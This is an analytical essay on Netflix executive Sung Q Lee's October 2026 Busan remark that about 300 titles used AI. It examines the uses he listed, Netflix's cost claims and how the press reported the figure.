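# A Netflix executive's October 2026 statement that about 300 titles have used AI

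## The Busan panel and what Sung Q Lee said

On October 10, 2026, Sung Q Lee, a senior production executive at Netflix, told an audience at the Busan International Film Festival in South Korea that about 300 Netflix titles had used artificial intelligence. A title is one film or one series, so a series of forty episodes counts once. Most of the argument over AI in film concerns generative AI, which is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from prompts or reference material.

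Lee spoke on a panel about AI in filmmaking at Dongseo University's Centum Campus. Netflix hosted the panel with the Motion Picture Association. *Busan film fest, Netflix expand Creative Asia workshop to record scale* (Jhoo, 2026) describes the association as an organisation representing the major US studios. The panel was part of Creative Asia, a one-day programme for emerging filmmakers that Netflix runs at the festival.

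### Creative Asia and its audience

Creative Asia began in 2024 as an invitation-only forum. More than 130 emerging filmmakers, some of them film students, came that year, according to Netflix's *Supporting APAC Creators* (2024). Netflix's *Creative Asia at BIFF 2025* (2025) puts attendance at the second edition at over 250, including press and industry leaders. The 2026 edition, by then an official festival programme, drew more than 400 emerging filmmakers, according to 홍 (2026), in *넷플릭스, 부산국제영화제서 K콘텐츠 성공 비결 공유*, a ZDNet Korea report that relayed Netflix's own account of the day. 남 (2026), in *BIFF #6호 [화보] 단 하루 열리는 영화 학교, 넷플릭스 크리에이티브 아시아!*, a photo report for the Korean film magazine Cine21, described a long queue outside the hall early in the morning and a full house of creators and industry people. Sessions ran from ten until five and included three masterclasses, three industry talks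 and two workshops.

Netflix says it wants to help the region's next generation of creators turn their ideas into stories for the screen. It also has a commercial reason to be there. By the company's figures, Asia-Pacific productions make up more than half of its global top ten for non-English titles, up from about 30% five years ago. Netflix has worked with more than 350 production companies in the region over the past decade. The Japan Times (2025) described the previous year's edition as a programme highlighting Netflix's ambitions in Asia.

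One of the 2026 workshops taught participants how Netflix decides which shows to finance, and many of the people in the building hoped to sell something to the company. A production executive who tells that audience how Netflix titles already use AI also gives them some idea of what Netflix will accept from them. This probably explains the practical tone of his remarks.

### The speakers

Netflix's *Creative Asia Returns to BIFF*, a press release of September 16, 2026, gives the panel's title as "AI in Filmmaking: New Tools, New Possibilities" and names the film critic Youn Sung-eun as moderator. The panel had three speakers.

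Lee is Netflix's senior director of production for Asia-Pacific. The company's 2025 page on Creative Asia adds "ex-India" to that title; the 2026 release does not. The Asia Business Daily gives his Korean name as Lee Sungkyu. Production executives handle crews, safety, training and technology. Lee had taken part in both earlier editions, and in 2025 he told the audience that Netflix wanted production teams to have training so they could "use the latest tech or enter new career paths".

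Kang Yun-sung (also spelled Kang Yoon-sung) is the Korean director of *The Outlaws*. He and Kwon Han-seul, a filmmaker who specialises in AI, directed *Run to the West*, which opened in South Korean cinemas in October 2025 and was billed as the country's first film to use AI at every stage of production. Kang told the panel that he expected AI to substantially cut the cost of his next film, *The Gulf of Aden*, which is about military operations at sea.

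Kimball Thurston, chief technology officer of Wētā FX, the New Zealand visual effects studio that worked on the *Avatar* films, made the most technical remarks of the three. According to *Netflix revela uso de inteligência artificial em cerca de 300 títulos*, an article by Rafael Santos for the Brazilian entertainment site ANMTV, Thurston said that some AI applications work as auxiliary tools and do not alter the artist's creative intention. He also mentioned limits, including the difficulty of reproducing colours accurately. An effects shot has to sit between shots from a real camera, so a small colour error that nobody would notice in a stand-alone clip becomes obvious at the cut.

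All three speakers work with these tools or for companies that do. The announced line-up had nobody from a union of actors, writers or crew, so the doubts raised about AI, mostly by Kang, came from people who had already adopted it.

### Lee's words and the reporters' paraphrase

Very little of what Lee said is available as direct quotation. The main English source is The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec*, a hostile news item that Dennis Perkins wrote the day after the panel. Perkins quotes Lee twice. In one quotation, Lee says filmmakers now use AI for pre-visualization, production design, "working out set-dressing concepts ahead of time", editing "and of course" VFX. The other is just the phrase "about 300".

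Everything around those two words is Perkins's phrasing, including the statement that the 300 titles reached the service over "the past few years". He credits the figure to *The Hollywood Reporter*. Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, reported that Netflix had already given the same number in July for 2026 alone. Perkins also notes that Lee did not list the films and series.

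Even in the longer quotation, Perkins's article puts the word "AI" in square brackets, which usually means a journalist has replaced a pronoun or other wording to make a sentence readable on its own. Lee may have said "it", "generative AI", or something looser. The difference matters a little because effects studios used machine learning for routine jobs well before generative AI arrived, so a count of titles that used any AI would be larger than a count of those that used generative AI.

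Santos's October 13 article is the fullest account of the panel, but it is in Portuguese and paraphrases throughout. Santos reports that Lee said Netflix had used AI at different stages of production on about 300 titles, but gives no period. His list of uses has the same items as Perkins's, in the same order. This is some evidence that the list is right, but it could equally mean that both writers worked from the same report, so I would not count them as independent sources. Santos does not say whether he attended the panel.

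Perkins also writes, again without quoting either of them, that Lee and Kang both suggested that East and West differ over AI, and that mainly Hollywood objects to what others regard as a useful tool. Santos does not report this. Neither writer reports Lee saying anything about disclosure, meaning a credit, label or public statement that tells viewers a title used generative AI.

### The five uses

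Film and television production has three stages: planning, shooting, and post-production, which covers everything after filming, including editing, visual effects, sound and colour. The first three uses on Lee's list belong to planning and the other two to post-production. Viewers would most like to know whether each use can leave generated footage (images that generative AI made wholly or in part) in the finished work.

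**Pre-visualization** means making rough moving images before filming to plan shots. They help a director work out where the camera should go, how long a chase should last and how much of a street the crew needs to build. Artists have usually made them with crude computer animation, but a generative tool can turn a sketch or a written description into a clip. Viewers normally never see the result. The Motion Picture Association's *From “Ice Age” to AI* covers an earlier seminar in Busan, where the director Carlos Saldanha said AI could save him time in preparing and pre-visualizing shots, although he still had trouble with resolution, quality and consistency. Those problems matter less in a planning clip than in the finished film.

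**Production design** determines the look of the story's world: its buildings, colours, materials and period. Designers draw concept images, and carpenters and painters build from them. Generative AI can quickly produce many variants of a concept image, but the camera films the physical set, so the generated image usually doesn't appear on screen. A generated image does appear if the crew prints it and hangs it on the set as a poster, or shows it as a landscape on a screen behind the actors.

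**Set dressing** is the furniture, curtains, crockery and clutter that make a set look lived in. Lee spoke of working out concepts for it "ahead of time", so the AI is used in planning, and the furniture on set is still real.

**Editing** means choosing, ordering and trimming shots. Lee's word covers using AI to search hours of material for a line of dialogue or assemble a first rough version, which adds no images to the film. It also covers using AI to generate extra frames that lengthen a shot that ends too soon, as some editing programs can do, and viewers see those frames.

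**Visual effects**, or VFX, are images that artists create or alter by computer and combine with filmed footage. Generated footage reaches the screen most directly this way. Santos reports the panel's example of *Glory*, an Indian Netflix production whose makers combined visual effects with generative tools to fill scenes with large crowds. But AI sometimes produces no picture even in effects work, such as when it traces an actor's outline so that an artist can replace the background.

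A title is AI-assisted if its makers used AI at any of these points, even if no generated footage survives in the final cut. Lee's list therefore ranges from a discarded planning sketch to a crowd that fills the frame, and in the published accounts he did not say how many of the 300 titles fall at either end. As Perkins and Santos report it, the list does not include writing, acting, music or dubbing.

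### The closing point, and how the account spread

Kang warned that automating creative stages could reduce film professionals' role and weaken the collaboration that characterizes filmmaking. Kang added that AI images had improved but that conveying emotion with them was still hard. Lee agreed that human involvement remained fundamental. Santos writes that Lee ended the panel by saying new tools would keep transforming film and television, while stressing the importance of stories that people conceive and tell. No English quotation of this closing remark has surfaced, so its exact wording is unknown.

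Netflix's September announcement had already promised that the speakers would address "the essential role of human-first creativity", so his comment was not a concession that the discussion drew out of him. Shackleton (2026) attended this panel and another on AI filmmaking that the video-generation company Kling AI hosted, and covered both in *BUSAN 2026* under the heading "We Still Need Humans". She was struck by how far the messaging had shifted since the year before.

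The figure of about 300 titles was reported more widely than the closing point. *The Hollywood Reporter* published it first, based on Perkins's account, and his own article followed on October 11. Within days, the Lithuanian news site 15min published *„Netflix“ atskleidė dirbtinio intelekto naudojimo mastą*, whose headline changed "about 300 titles" to almost 300 films. Netflix issued a summary of Creative Asia on October 12. In 홍's report of that summary, Kang and Thurston explain that AI makes production more efficient and takes over repetitive work, but the report doesn't mention Lee's remarks or the figure of 300. No transcript or recording of the panel appears to be public.

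## The case for: scenes that budgets would have ruled out

According to ANMTV, Lee told the Busan audience that generative tools can rescue sequences that a production would otherwise discard for lack of money or time. Netflix had made the same argument to investors three months earlier. In its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the company wrote that in some cases productions "would have had to leave out key shots and sequences" without generative AI. In the earnings interview that day, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said this was true of "many" cases (Netflix, 2026).

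A film has a fixed budget and a delivery date. Before shooting, the producers price the shots that need effects and often scale down the expensive ones. A match in a full stadium, for example, becomes a scene in the players' tunnel with the noise of a crowd overhead. If a new tool halves the price of the stadium shot, the director can keep it. Netflix says that filmmakers still decide what a scene should contain and that AI changes what they can afford.

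This argument is most persuasive for productions outside Hollywood. Netflix makes films and series in more than 50 countries, and a drama shot in Mumbai or São Paulo usually has much less to spend on effects than an American one. Two of the three titles Netflix named in July come from India and Brazil. ANMTV reports that Kang made a similar point at the Busan panel, saying that producers could now reconsider films they had ruled out on cost, including science fiction.

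### *Glory* and the price of a crowd

Lee's example was the crowd scenes in the boxing drama *Glory*. The savings from the generative step depend on how effects artists would usually fill an arena.

The production first hires as many extras as it can afford, perhaps a few hundred, and seats them where the camera will see them best. If the camera stays still, the crew can film the same extras several times, moving them to a different block of seats and having them swap coats and hats between takes. An artist then combines the takes into one picture, so three hundred people can appear to fill a hall that seats three thousand.

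A moving camera makes this much harder, because the separate takes no longer line up. Artists then turn to digital spectators:

1. They work out the camera's path from the filmed footage, so that anything they add will shift in perspective along with the real ring.
2. They build a few dozen digital people, often from scans of the extras, and record performers clapping, shouting and standing up to supply the movements.
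3. Crowd software places thousands of copies in the seats and varies their clothes and timing to hide the repetition.
4. Lighting artists imitate the arena's lamps, and computers calculate each frame.
5. Other artists trace the boxers, the referee and the ropes, frame by frame, so that the new crowd sits behind them.
6. A compositor layers everything together and matches the colour, focus, grain and haze.

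A request from the director for a rowdier upper tier can send the shot back to the second or third step.

A generative tool mainly replaces the work of building, animating, lighting and rendering the digital people. An artist can give the model the filmed shot, mark the empty seats and add pictures of the extras as a guide to dress and mood. The model returns footage with the seats filled and the lighting roughly right. The artist can ask for another version with a rowdier crowd. The tracing and compositing remain, and someone has to check for the mistakes these models tend to make, such as a face that changes partway through the shot.

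Mohsen Mousavi, a vice-president at Eyeline, an effects studio that Netflix owns, described work of this kind in a talk in Turin. According to *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, Фильм Про's Russian report on the talk, the actor performs first, and artists then use AI to rebuild the crowd, change the location or lighting, or move the camera. Eyeline does not generate the whole shot from a text prompt. Mousavi said that generative models can do 60 to 70% of the job. That leaves a good deal of skilled work before a shot is fit for a film, including fixing the trouble with colour that Thurston described in Busan. A boxing hall is a fairly easy place to try the method, since the spectators sit in dim light behind the two people everyone is watching.

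Mousavi was speaking generally, and ANMTV doesn't explain how the makers of *Glory* divided the work between conventional effects and AI. It also offers no evidence beyond Lee's word that the crowd scenes were at risk. Directors have filmed boxing for a century without thousands of spectators, by keeping the camera close to the ring and leaving the back of the hall dark. *Glory* would almost certainly have had its fights anyway, but on a limited budget it could plausibly have lost the wide shots that show how big the occasion is. Netflix's letter includes neither an effects company's quote for the conventional version nor a shot list from before the makers decided to use AI, either of which would help settle the matter.

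### *Brazil '70* and *The American Experiment*

The letter names *Glory* and two other titles and gives examples of what the tools made: larger crowds, historical battles, and establishing shots (wide views that show where a story takes place). Netflix did not match the examples to the titles. Cartoon Brew's *Netflix Used GenAI Workflows On Nearly 300 Titles This Year So Far* points out that all three titles are live-action.

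*Brazil '70: The Third Star* (*Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*) dramatises Brazil's third World Cup win, in 1970. The series probably used AI for crowds and establishing shots. More than 100,000 people watched the final in Mexico City, and a production that recreates it needs packed stands, period clothing and a stadium with no modern seats or advertising. Netflix reported no saving of time or money for this series.

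It is also harder than with *Glory* to say what would have happened without AI, because the production had another way to show a full stadium. Television cameras filmed the real tournament in colour, so a director short of money could have cut to archive footage for the widest views. A generated stadium may well be better, since the picture quality would have changed abruptly at each cut and the actors would not have been in the shot.

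Netflix gave specific figures only for *The American Experiment*, a five-episode documentary series. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, writes that Martin Sheen voices George Washington and that the series also features recent politicians, including Kamala Harris and Mike Pence. The battle scenes are most likely from this series, since nobody filmed Washington's wars. Sarandos told analysts that the series has 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", which its makers produced "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options". He did not say what he meant by "AI-enhanced", which could cover a wholly generated battle or a few filmed actors with a generated army behind them.

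In the same answer he said that AI had expanded the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before". This is hard to reconcile with the saving. Suppose a battle costs $1 million with conventional effects and $500,000 with AI. If the makers would have filmed it anyway, AI has saved them $500,000. If they would have dropped it, they have gained a battle but spent $500,000 more than they otherwise would have. AI may have saved money on some minutes of the series and made others possible, but Sarandos gave one figure for all 17 minutes.

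"Previous options" is vague too. History documentaries have usually shown battles with paintings, maps and a few re-enactors in smoke, all of which cost far less than an army of digital soldiers. If he was comparing AI with the digital army, half the cost might still be more than the series would ever have spent on a battle. The claim that AI widened the scope of the series would then be right, but the saving would be relative to an option the series would never have paid for.

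The question Sarandos was answering helps to explain why he made both claims at once. Sean Diffley, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, had asked whether AI could affect the $20 billion that Netflix expects to spend on content, or whether the company would put the savings into more content and better pay for talent. Sarandos replied that the savings would "likely be reinvested into more content", and did not address pay. Gerut reports the exchange alongside a rise in content spending from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025, and a fall of as much as 9% in the share price after the results came out. Investors facing higher spending and a falling share price want to hear about efficiency, while filmmakers would much rather hear about scenes they can keep. The rise in spending fits Sarandos's account that cheaper shots lead to more shots rather than smaller budgets, although part of it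 comes from Netflix's move into live programming.

### *El Eternauta*, the first example

Netflix was making this case a year before the July letter. *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series about the survivors of a toxic snowfall, came out on April 30, 2025. In July 2025, Sarandos presented it as the first Netflix original with AI-generated footage in the finished work. *Netflix confirms AI use to produce shows '10x faster'* (Ngo, 2025) says the footage shows a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show* (Shibu, 2025) reports Sarandos's claim that the work took a tenth of the usual time and that audiences were "thrilled" with the result.

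A collapsing building is expensive to create conventionally because artists have to simulate how the masonry breaks, falls and throws up dust, and each attempt takes time to compute. A tenfold gain in speed could let a series with a modest budget attempt the shot. That figure, like the others, comes from Netflix. It describes one short piece of work, chosen because it went well, so it is a poor guide to what AI saves across a whole series. Sarandos said then that AI could help creators make films and series "better, not just cheaper", and he has used versions of that line ever since.

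### InterPositive and the missing shot

InterPositive is a film technology company that the actor Ben Affleck started and Netflix bought in March 2026, reportedly for up to $600 million. Its best-known tool makes pickups, the short, unspectacular shots that a director finds missing once editing has begun, such as a hand on a door handle or a reaction from across the table.

Pickups are surprisingly expensive because the crew has to rebuild a set and the actors have to fly back months later, sometimes with different hair or a different build for another part. In *Netflix Co-CEO Ted Sarandos Talks AI*, an account of an interview in New Delhi for the site What's on Netflix, Moore puts reshoots and pickups at up to 20% of a production's budget. Sarandos said in the interview that InterPositive lets a filmmaker generate the missing shot from the film's own footage, "almost like a visual effect".

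Moore takes this to mean that the software learns only from that one film. Sarandos was less precise, calling the AI "kind of trained in film school" and saying it had not necessarily learned from every film. That suggests a model with some general training in how films look, which then works from a particular production's footage. The difference matters to anyone who objects to AI companies training on other people's films without permission, and in that remark he did not say what the "film school" consisted of.

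For pickups, the claim that a scene would otherwise suffer is quite believable. Editors often can't get a shot they want because the set is gone and the actor is busy, so they edit the scene without it. But InterPositive can't have contributed much to the examples in the July letter. Netflix had owned it for only about four months by then, and Sarandos told analysts that it was "early days" for the company. He added that Netflix has other generative tools at Eyeline and its animation lab.

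### Who makes the decisions

Netflix also argues that filmmakers stay in charge. Sarandos told analysts that "it takes great artists to make something great" and that AI does not change this. In New Delhi he added that cutting costs may even do harm if it doesn't improve the product. He described a Chinese maker of micro-dramas (series in very short episodes for phones) whose audience engagement fell by 70% after it switched entirely to AI-generated content. He thought viewers were rejecting a "lack of humanity". Moore's account does not name the company, which makes the figure hard to check, and Sarandos acknowledged that the reaction might not last. His assurance that AI won't replace storytellers therefore rests partly on what audiences currently accept.

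He also has a commercial argument, which may be the better one. *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher’s ‘Cliff Booth’ Possible* (Bryant, 2026) quotes him telling an investor conference on December 7 that "there's a way bigger business in better movies than there are in cheaper movies". Netflix earns most of its revenue from subscriptions. If AI made its films cheaper but noticeably worse, the company could lose more from cancellations than it saved on effects.

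Thurston's narrower claim in Busan, that some AI tools leave the artist's intention alone, is easier to test. He works for Wētā FX and was not speaking for Netflix. The claim is plainly true of software that traces an actor's outline, because the correct outline exists before the software starts and the artist can see whether the result matches it. It is less clearly true of a generated crowd, because the artist asks for a noisy hall and the model determines what each spectator looks like and does. But a director who hires four hundred extras doesn't choose each gesture either, so the loss of control is small for people in the background. It would be much larger if a model were changing what a leading actor does.

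*The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, David Fincher's film for Netflix with Brad Pitt, comes close to that line. Sarandos said at the December conference that AI had taken over only some menial technical work on the film and that everything creative was human. Some early viewers disagree. Landymore (2026), in *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI*, quotes the filmmaker and critic Patrick Tomasso, who believes he saw "full body performance swaps" as well as generated signs, fire and traffic. If he is right about the performances, AI did more than the menial work Sarandos described.

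None of this means Fincher lost control of his film. He is famous for correcting flaws that nobody else would notice, and Landymore reports that he had already used generative AI to tidy the composition of shots in the restoration of *Se7en*. Bloomberg reported in March that he was using InterPositive's tools, and he defends the digital alterations himself in The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema”* (2026). In GamesRadar+'s *28 Days Later director Danny Boyle admits using "about 30 seconds"*, Boyle calls AI a useful tool "provided you use it respectfully". Both men have Netflix films to promote, but their word is still better evidence on this point than an executive's, because they know who made the decisions.

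Sarandos also said that AI made *Cliff Booth* possible, which is harder to accept than the same claim about a series from Argentina or India. Netflix expects to spend about $20 billion on content in a year and could have paid for conventional effects in a Brad Pitt film, so "possible" here probably means possible at the price Netflix was willing to pay. The same doubt applies to the smaller productions, though less strongly, because Netflix itself set or agreed to the budgets of the originals that it says could not have afforded a scene.

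## The case against, and how the press reported the statement

Dennis Perkins's October 11 article for The A.V. Club sides with viewers who would rather not watch AI-made images at all. He complains that people have watched AI-made material without knowing it, that Lee gave no list of titles, and that the savings come out of other people's work. He doesn't address the crowds or battles that a production couldn't afford without AI.

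### Perkins's objections

The article is short, and much of it is invective. Perkins calls AI a "creeping scourge" and says it is destroying jobs and the environment, but offers no evidence for either claim. Still, his arguments are better than his tone, and they are worth stating more fully than he does.

Perkins's main argument is about choice, and he writes of viewers' "principled stands" against AI. A viewer might want to stop paying for AI because they object to how AI companies gathered their training material, the electricity they use, or what the technology does to film workers. People who avoid certain foods on principle can read the packet, but a subscriber who learns that about 300 Netflix titles used AI, and not which ones, can only cancel or keep watching and accept that some of the pictures may be generated. Better technology doesn't help, because this viewer is less likely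 to notice a more convincing generated crowd.

An obvious objection to Perkins's argument is that filmmakers have never told audiences which castles were models and which skies were paintings. Perkins doesn't consider this, but those who agree with him could answer that hardly anyone objected to models on principle, so few people needed to know. The disagreement is over whether generative AI is one more effects technique or a practice that people can reasonably refuse to support.

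He mentions the missing list only in a parenthesis, though it matters for more than choice. Without it, nobody outside Netflix can check the total or work out how many of the titles contain generated footage. Netflix also decides which productions the public hears about, and so far it has named a handful, all as successes. A series on which the AI work went badly, or the crew objected to it, could be among the 300 without the public knowing. Netflix might answer that a list would unfairly expose a director who used AI for one planning sketch to the kind of suspicion that Fincher's film attracted. That worry is reasonable, but it would only arise if many viewers cared whether AI was used.

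The labour objection rests on Kang's statement to the panel that AI would reduce the cost of *The Gulf of Aden* by around 40%, partly by replacing conventional effects and partly by shortening the shoot. A large share of any film's budget pays for people's time, so a cut of that size would almost certainly mean less paid work on it. Netflix's argument about scenes that budgets would have ruled out applies only to work that nobody would have paid for anyway, so it doesn't rebut the objection.

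But the 40% figure is poor evidence about Netflix. Lee's quoted words don't mention money, and neither Perkins nor Santos, in his ANMTV article, describes *The Gulf of Aden* as a Netflix film. Santos adds that the filmmakers calculated the figure to raise finance, and that they made the film's test video entirely with AI. Perkins could have made the same point with Netflix's own claim to have halved the cost of footage in *The American Experiment*.

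Perkins also brings up quality, writing that *Run to the West* failed at the box office and with critics, and calling its visuals "crappy". This fits poorly with the complaint about secrecy, since viewers who can see that AI work is bad don't need to be told about it. He seems to realise this, and in his last sentence he sets aside films that depend on AI throughout and returns to uses that viewers don't notice. The film was never a close comparison, because according to Santos it used AI mainly to composite images and create creatures, and audiences look much more closely at creatures than at spectators in the back rows of a boxing hall.

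### The headline and the quoted words

Perkins's article ran under the headline "You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec". In his quoted remarks, Lee listed the stages at which productions use AI and gave the total number of titles that have used it, but he didn't mention viewers.

It is fair to conclude that AI is common in Netflix productions and that some of it is used in post-production, where generated images can end up on screen. Netflix has also acknowledged generated footage in several titles by name. Many regular subscribers have therefore probably seen some, and for them the headline is true. But it doesn't follow that any particular reader has, or that all 300 titles contain generated footage. The line below the headline, that some 300 productions have "employed" the technology, is more careful and close to what Lee said. At many publications an editor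 writes the headline, which may explain the mismatch.

The word "ingested" likens viewers to people who have eaten an ingredient that the packet didn't list. The comparison sums up the argument about choice concisely, but it also suggests that the ingredient is harmful, and Perkins doesn't argue that watching a generated crowd harms anybody.

"Boasts" contradicts "let slip", the phrase he uses at the end, because a boast is deliberate. "Boasts" is defensible, since Lee was speaking at his employer's own event about tools it wants filmmakers to accept, and a large round number helps persuade them. But Lee's wording is flat, and his "of course" before VFX sounds more like listing routine facts than showing off.

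"Let slip" is wrong because Netflix had already given its shareholders the same figure in July. The gadget magazine Stuff quoted the passage at the time, along with the names of three productions. Washenko (2026) covered it for the technology site Engadget on July 16, in *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year*. Netflix had also advertised the subject of the Busan panel more than three weeks ahead.

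Others had treated the number as a confession before Perkins did. Stuff called the shareholder letter an "admission", and GamesRadar+ ran the headline *Netflix admits to using GenAI*. In the letter, Netflix was telling investors about efficiency, not confessing, and it clearly expected them to be pleased. The most likely explanation is that these outlets write for people who love films and games, many of whom dislike AI in them, so the writers thought Netflix should be embarrassed by a figure it had offered as good news. Washenko's headline uses the neutral "says" and is just as informative.

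Perkins also goes beyond the record when he writes that Lee "essentially chuckled" at viewers who object to AI. The word "essentially" marks this as interpretation, and no published remark of Lee's refers to those viewers. The closest is a suggestion, attributed to him without a quotation, that mainly Hollywood objects. If Lee did say that, some irritation is understandable, because it treats an objection about consent and wages as a local attitude.

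Perkins also writes that AI is seeping into what people watch "without your knowledge". Neither account of the panel mentions Lee discussing what viewers know. Perkins presumably bases the claim on the lack of a list of the titles, which is reasonable for most of the 300. The claim is weaker for *Glory* and the other productions that Netflix has named, although viewers are unlikely to look for those names in a shareholder letter.

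### Whether Kang mentioned jobs

Perkins quotes Kang on the 40% saving, then remarks that "of course" the director doesn't mention the loss of industry jobs. Two days later, Santos reports Kang's warning that automation could shrink professionals' role and weaken collaboration.

The two accounts do not quite contradict each other. Santos's Portuguese phrase, *reduzir a participação de profissionais*, could mean that productions hire fewer people, or that the same people have less say in the work. The mention of collaboration slightly favours the second reading. Perkins's sentence is accurate if it refers only to the quotation just before it, in which Kang talks about effects, the shoot and the schedule. Most readers will take it to mean that Kang ignored the subject altogether, which is false if Santos is right.

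Perkins may not have known about the warning, since he doesn't claim to have been in Busan. Santos paraphrases it and names no source. 홍's report in ZDNet Korea partly supports his account, saying that the need for a human touch in matters of emotion was stressed at the same session. That matches Kang's remark about conveying emotion but doesn't confirm his warning about professionals. Santos is still probably right, since he had no obvious reason to invent a reservation in an article otherwise friendly to the technology.

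The omission hurts Perkins's case more than Kang's. Perkins presents Kang as an "AI-booster" who has given no thought to the people he will do without. A director who expects to save 40% but worries about what happens to his colleagues would support the labour objection far better, because he has seen the budget and has every reason to play the problem down.

### How other outlets covered the day

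ANMTV, which mostly covers anime, comics and television, led with the figure of 300 but used Kang's 40% in its summary line. Santos gives more room than Perkins to the speakers' doubts, including the technical ones, and the only one of Perkins's loaded verbs he uses is *revela* ("reveals"), in the headline. He doesn't mention that Lee didn't name the titles, and he quotes no critic from outside the panel. A Brazilian reader would think three professionals had held a sensible discussion about a useful tool, and wouldn't learn that anyone was angry about it.

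The Lithuanian site 15min also led with the number, presenting it as a revelation of the scale of Netflix's AI use. Its summary line attributes the information to company representatives and keeps the word "about". The headline misleadingly changes "titles" to "films", which suggests 300 feature films when many of the titles are series, and it omits what the AI did. The byline credits the site's culture desk rather than a named reporter, so this is probably a rewrite of someone else's story.

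홍's article in ZDNet Korea covers the same event with a very different emphasis, and only two sentences are about AI. Its photograph came from Netflix, and its headline is about the secrets of Korean content's success. 홍 reports that Netflix has filmed in more than 650 cities in the region and supported over 18,000 people through training programmes, and that the director Han Jun-hee thinks playing safe is the real risk. Santos presents the point about emotion as a limitation that Kang admits to, while 홍 includes it without naming a speaker, as a reassurance that people will always be needed. 홍 leaves out Kang's worry about professionals.

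Nam's first-hand report for Cine21 also skips the AI panel, though the omission doesn't mean much because the report is a photo feature. It covers Han's masterclass and a talk by three directors with work on Netflix. One of them, Son Gwang-min, joked to an audience of people starting out in film that an earlier short of his had drawn 15 comments on a film-rating app, while the one he co-directed and released through Netflix had drawn more than 7,000.

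The figure of 300 made headlines in the United States, Brazil and Lithuania but is missing from both Korean reports, probably partly because 홍 was working from Netflix's announcement. The figure was also three months old, so a reporter who remembered it from July had little reason to report it again, although Perkins, Santos and 15min all presented it as new.

None of these reports includes a response from a critic or a union. Perkins doesn't mention asking Netflix for comment, and no public reply from the company to his article has surfaced. No statement about Lee's remarks from a union or a named filmmaker has surfaced either, though a union may have issued one in a member bulletin that the press didn't pick up. Perkins does write that a growing list of entertainment professionals opposes AI, and he links to earlier A.V. Club stories, including one about the actor who played the Merovingian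 in the *Matrix* films. He also links to stories about Natasha Lyonne, Paul Schrader and *The Brutalist* as what he calls disappointing exceptions. All of these stories predate the panel, so the anger in the article about the 300-title figure is Perkins's own.

### "We Still Need Humans"

Liz Shackleton is the only reporter who both attended the panel and wrote about its message. The October 22 issue of her newsletter, Streamlined, led with co-production between Asian countries, followed by AI. Shackleton was less interested in any figure than in how the industry now talks about AI, and she called the change a "backtrack" in her headline.

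이데일리's *클링 AI, 부산 ACFM 2026서 영화 제작 AI 활용 사례 발표* (2026) reports that Kling presented examples of AI in film production on October 11, at a special industry panel at the Asian Contents & Film Market, the festival's trade fair. This was probably the Kling AI panel Shackleton attended. Like 홍's, the article relays a company's announcement. Shackleton found little news of productions or sales at the market and thinks such events are becoming places to exchange information, network and show off new technology. That gives companies like Kling a bigger part in the programme and a good reason to reassure potential customers.

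She is a little inconsistent about when the message changed. Her introduction dates the shift to the start of 2026, while her section on AI compares this year's festival with last year's. The message at the 2025 festival was already more cautious than "backtrack" suggests. The Motion Picture Association's account of its AI seminar there has "Opportunities and Concerns" in the title and refers to protecting intellectual property and the rights of industry workers. For the association, at least, the change looks like one of emphasis, though it may have been sharper at companies that sell AI tools.

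The Korean director Kim Sung-soo, who made the hit *12.12: The Day*, used to think AI would kill cinema, but he changed his mind while making an eight-minute short about a train and a giant insect. Фильм Про's *Как создатель корейского хита «12.12*, a Russian summary of a report in Variety, covers his talk at this year's festival. Kim had abandoned the short because the tools couldn't manage its main scene, in which the insect rams a packed carriage. A couple of months later, they could. He now plans to use the same method on a seven-part series, starting by generating an entire 15-minute motorway chase with AI.

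Kim's conversion is compatible with the message Shackleton heard, because he still needed a team of nine to make the short, including an art director for animation. Perkins's objection is about how many people will be employed. A company can promise that people will remain essential to filmmaking without promising to employ as many as before, and the published accounts of the Busan panel don't record Lee or anyone else promising to keep employment at the same level.

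## What the figure of 300 counts

Netflix first published the number on July 16, 2026, in the shareholder letter that came with its second-quarter results. The number appears in one sentence of a section on technology, not in the tables of financial results. Netflix wrote that productions had used "GenAI workflows" on roughly 300 of "our titles" in 2026, and that post-production had "the largest concentration of work". GenAI is short for generative AI, and a workflow is the series of steps a team follows to do a job.

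Perkins's quotation left it unclear whether Lee meant generative AI or any kind of AI. The July figure in the letter covers only generative AI. If Lee was using the same count, a series whose effects artists used conventional machine learning but not generative AI should not be among the 300. The letter deals separately with the AI that Netflix uses for search, recommendations and advertising, so an AI-made advertisement shown during a series would not add that series to the count.

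### What the July sentence covers

The date in the sentence applies to the use of AI, and Netflix gave no release dates. On a literal reading, the count would exclude a film that came out in January 2026 if its generated shots were finished in November 2025. It would also exclude *El Eternauta*, which came out in 2025. A series that used AI in post-production in June 2026 would be included, even if its release was planned for 2027.

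Reporters changed this wording within two days. CBS News' *Netflix says about 300 films have utilized AI* (2026) replaced "titles" with "films" in its headline, although two of the three productions named in the article are series. IBC, which covers the broadcasting industry, began its report with "nearly 300 titles on its platform", which excludes anything unreleased, and then gave a version closer to the letter. Outlook Respawn's *Netflix Says 300 Titles Used Generative AI in 2026* (2026) describes the titles as "released in 2026" in its highlights and "released or streaming in 2026" in its opening paragraph. Those are very different groups, since a series from 2019 may still be streaming.

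Netflix's claim about post-production also became stronger when others repeated it. Lang wrote that "most of the work" took place there, and Gerut's article for Fortune (2026) put "the bulk of it" there. But Netflix said only that the largest concentration was there, which could be less than half. If 40% of the work took place in post-production, 35% in planning and 25% elsewhere, Netflix's sentence would still be true. The sentence also describes the amount of work, not the number of titles. A few productions with long generated battles could account for much of the post-production work while most of the 300 used AI only for planning.

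### Why the number should have grown by October

Lang took the July figure to cover the first half of 2026. Netflix gave no cut-off date, but the count can't cover more than about six and a half months. The A.V. Club's report on the October panel gave the same number for "the past few years".

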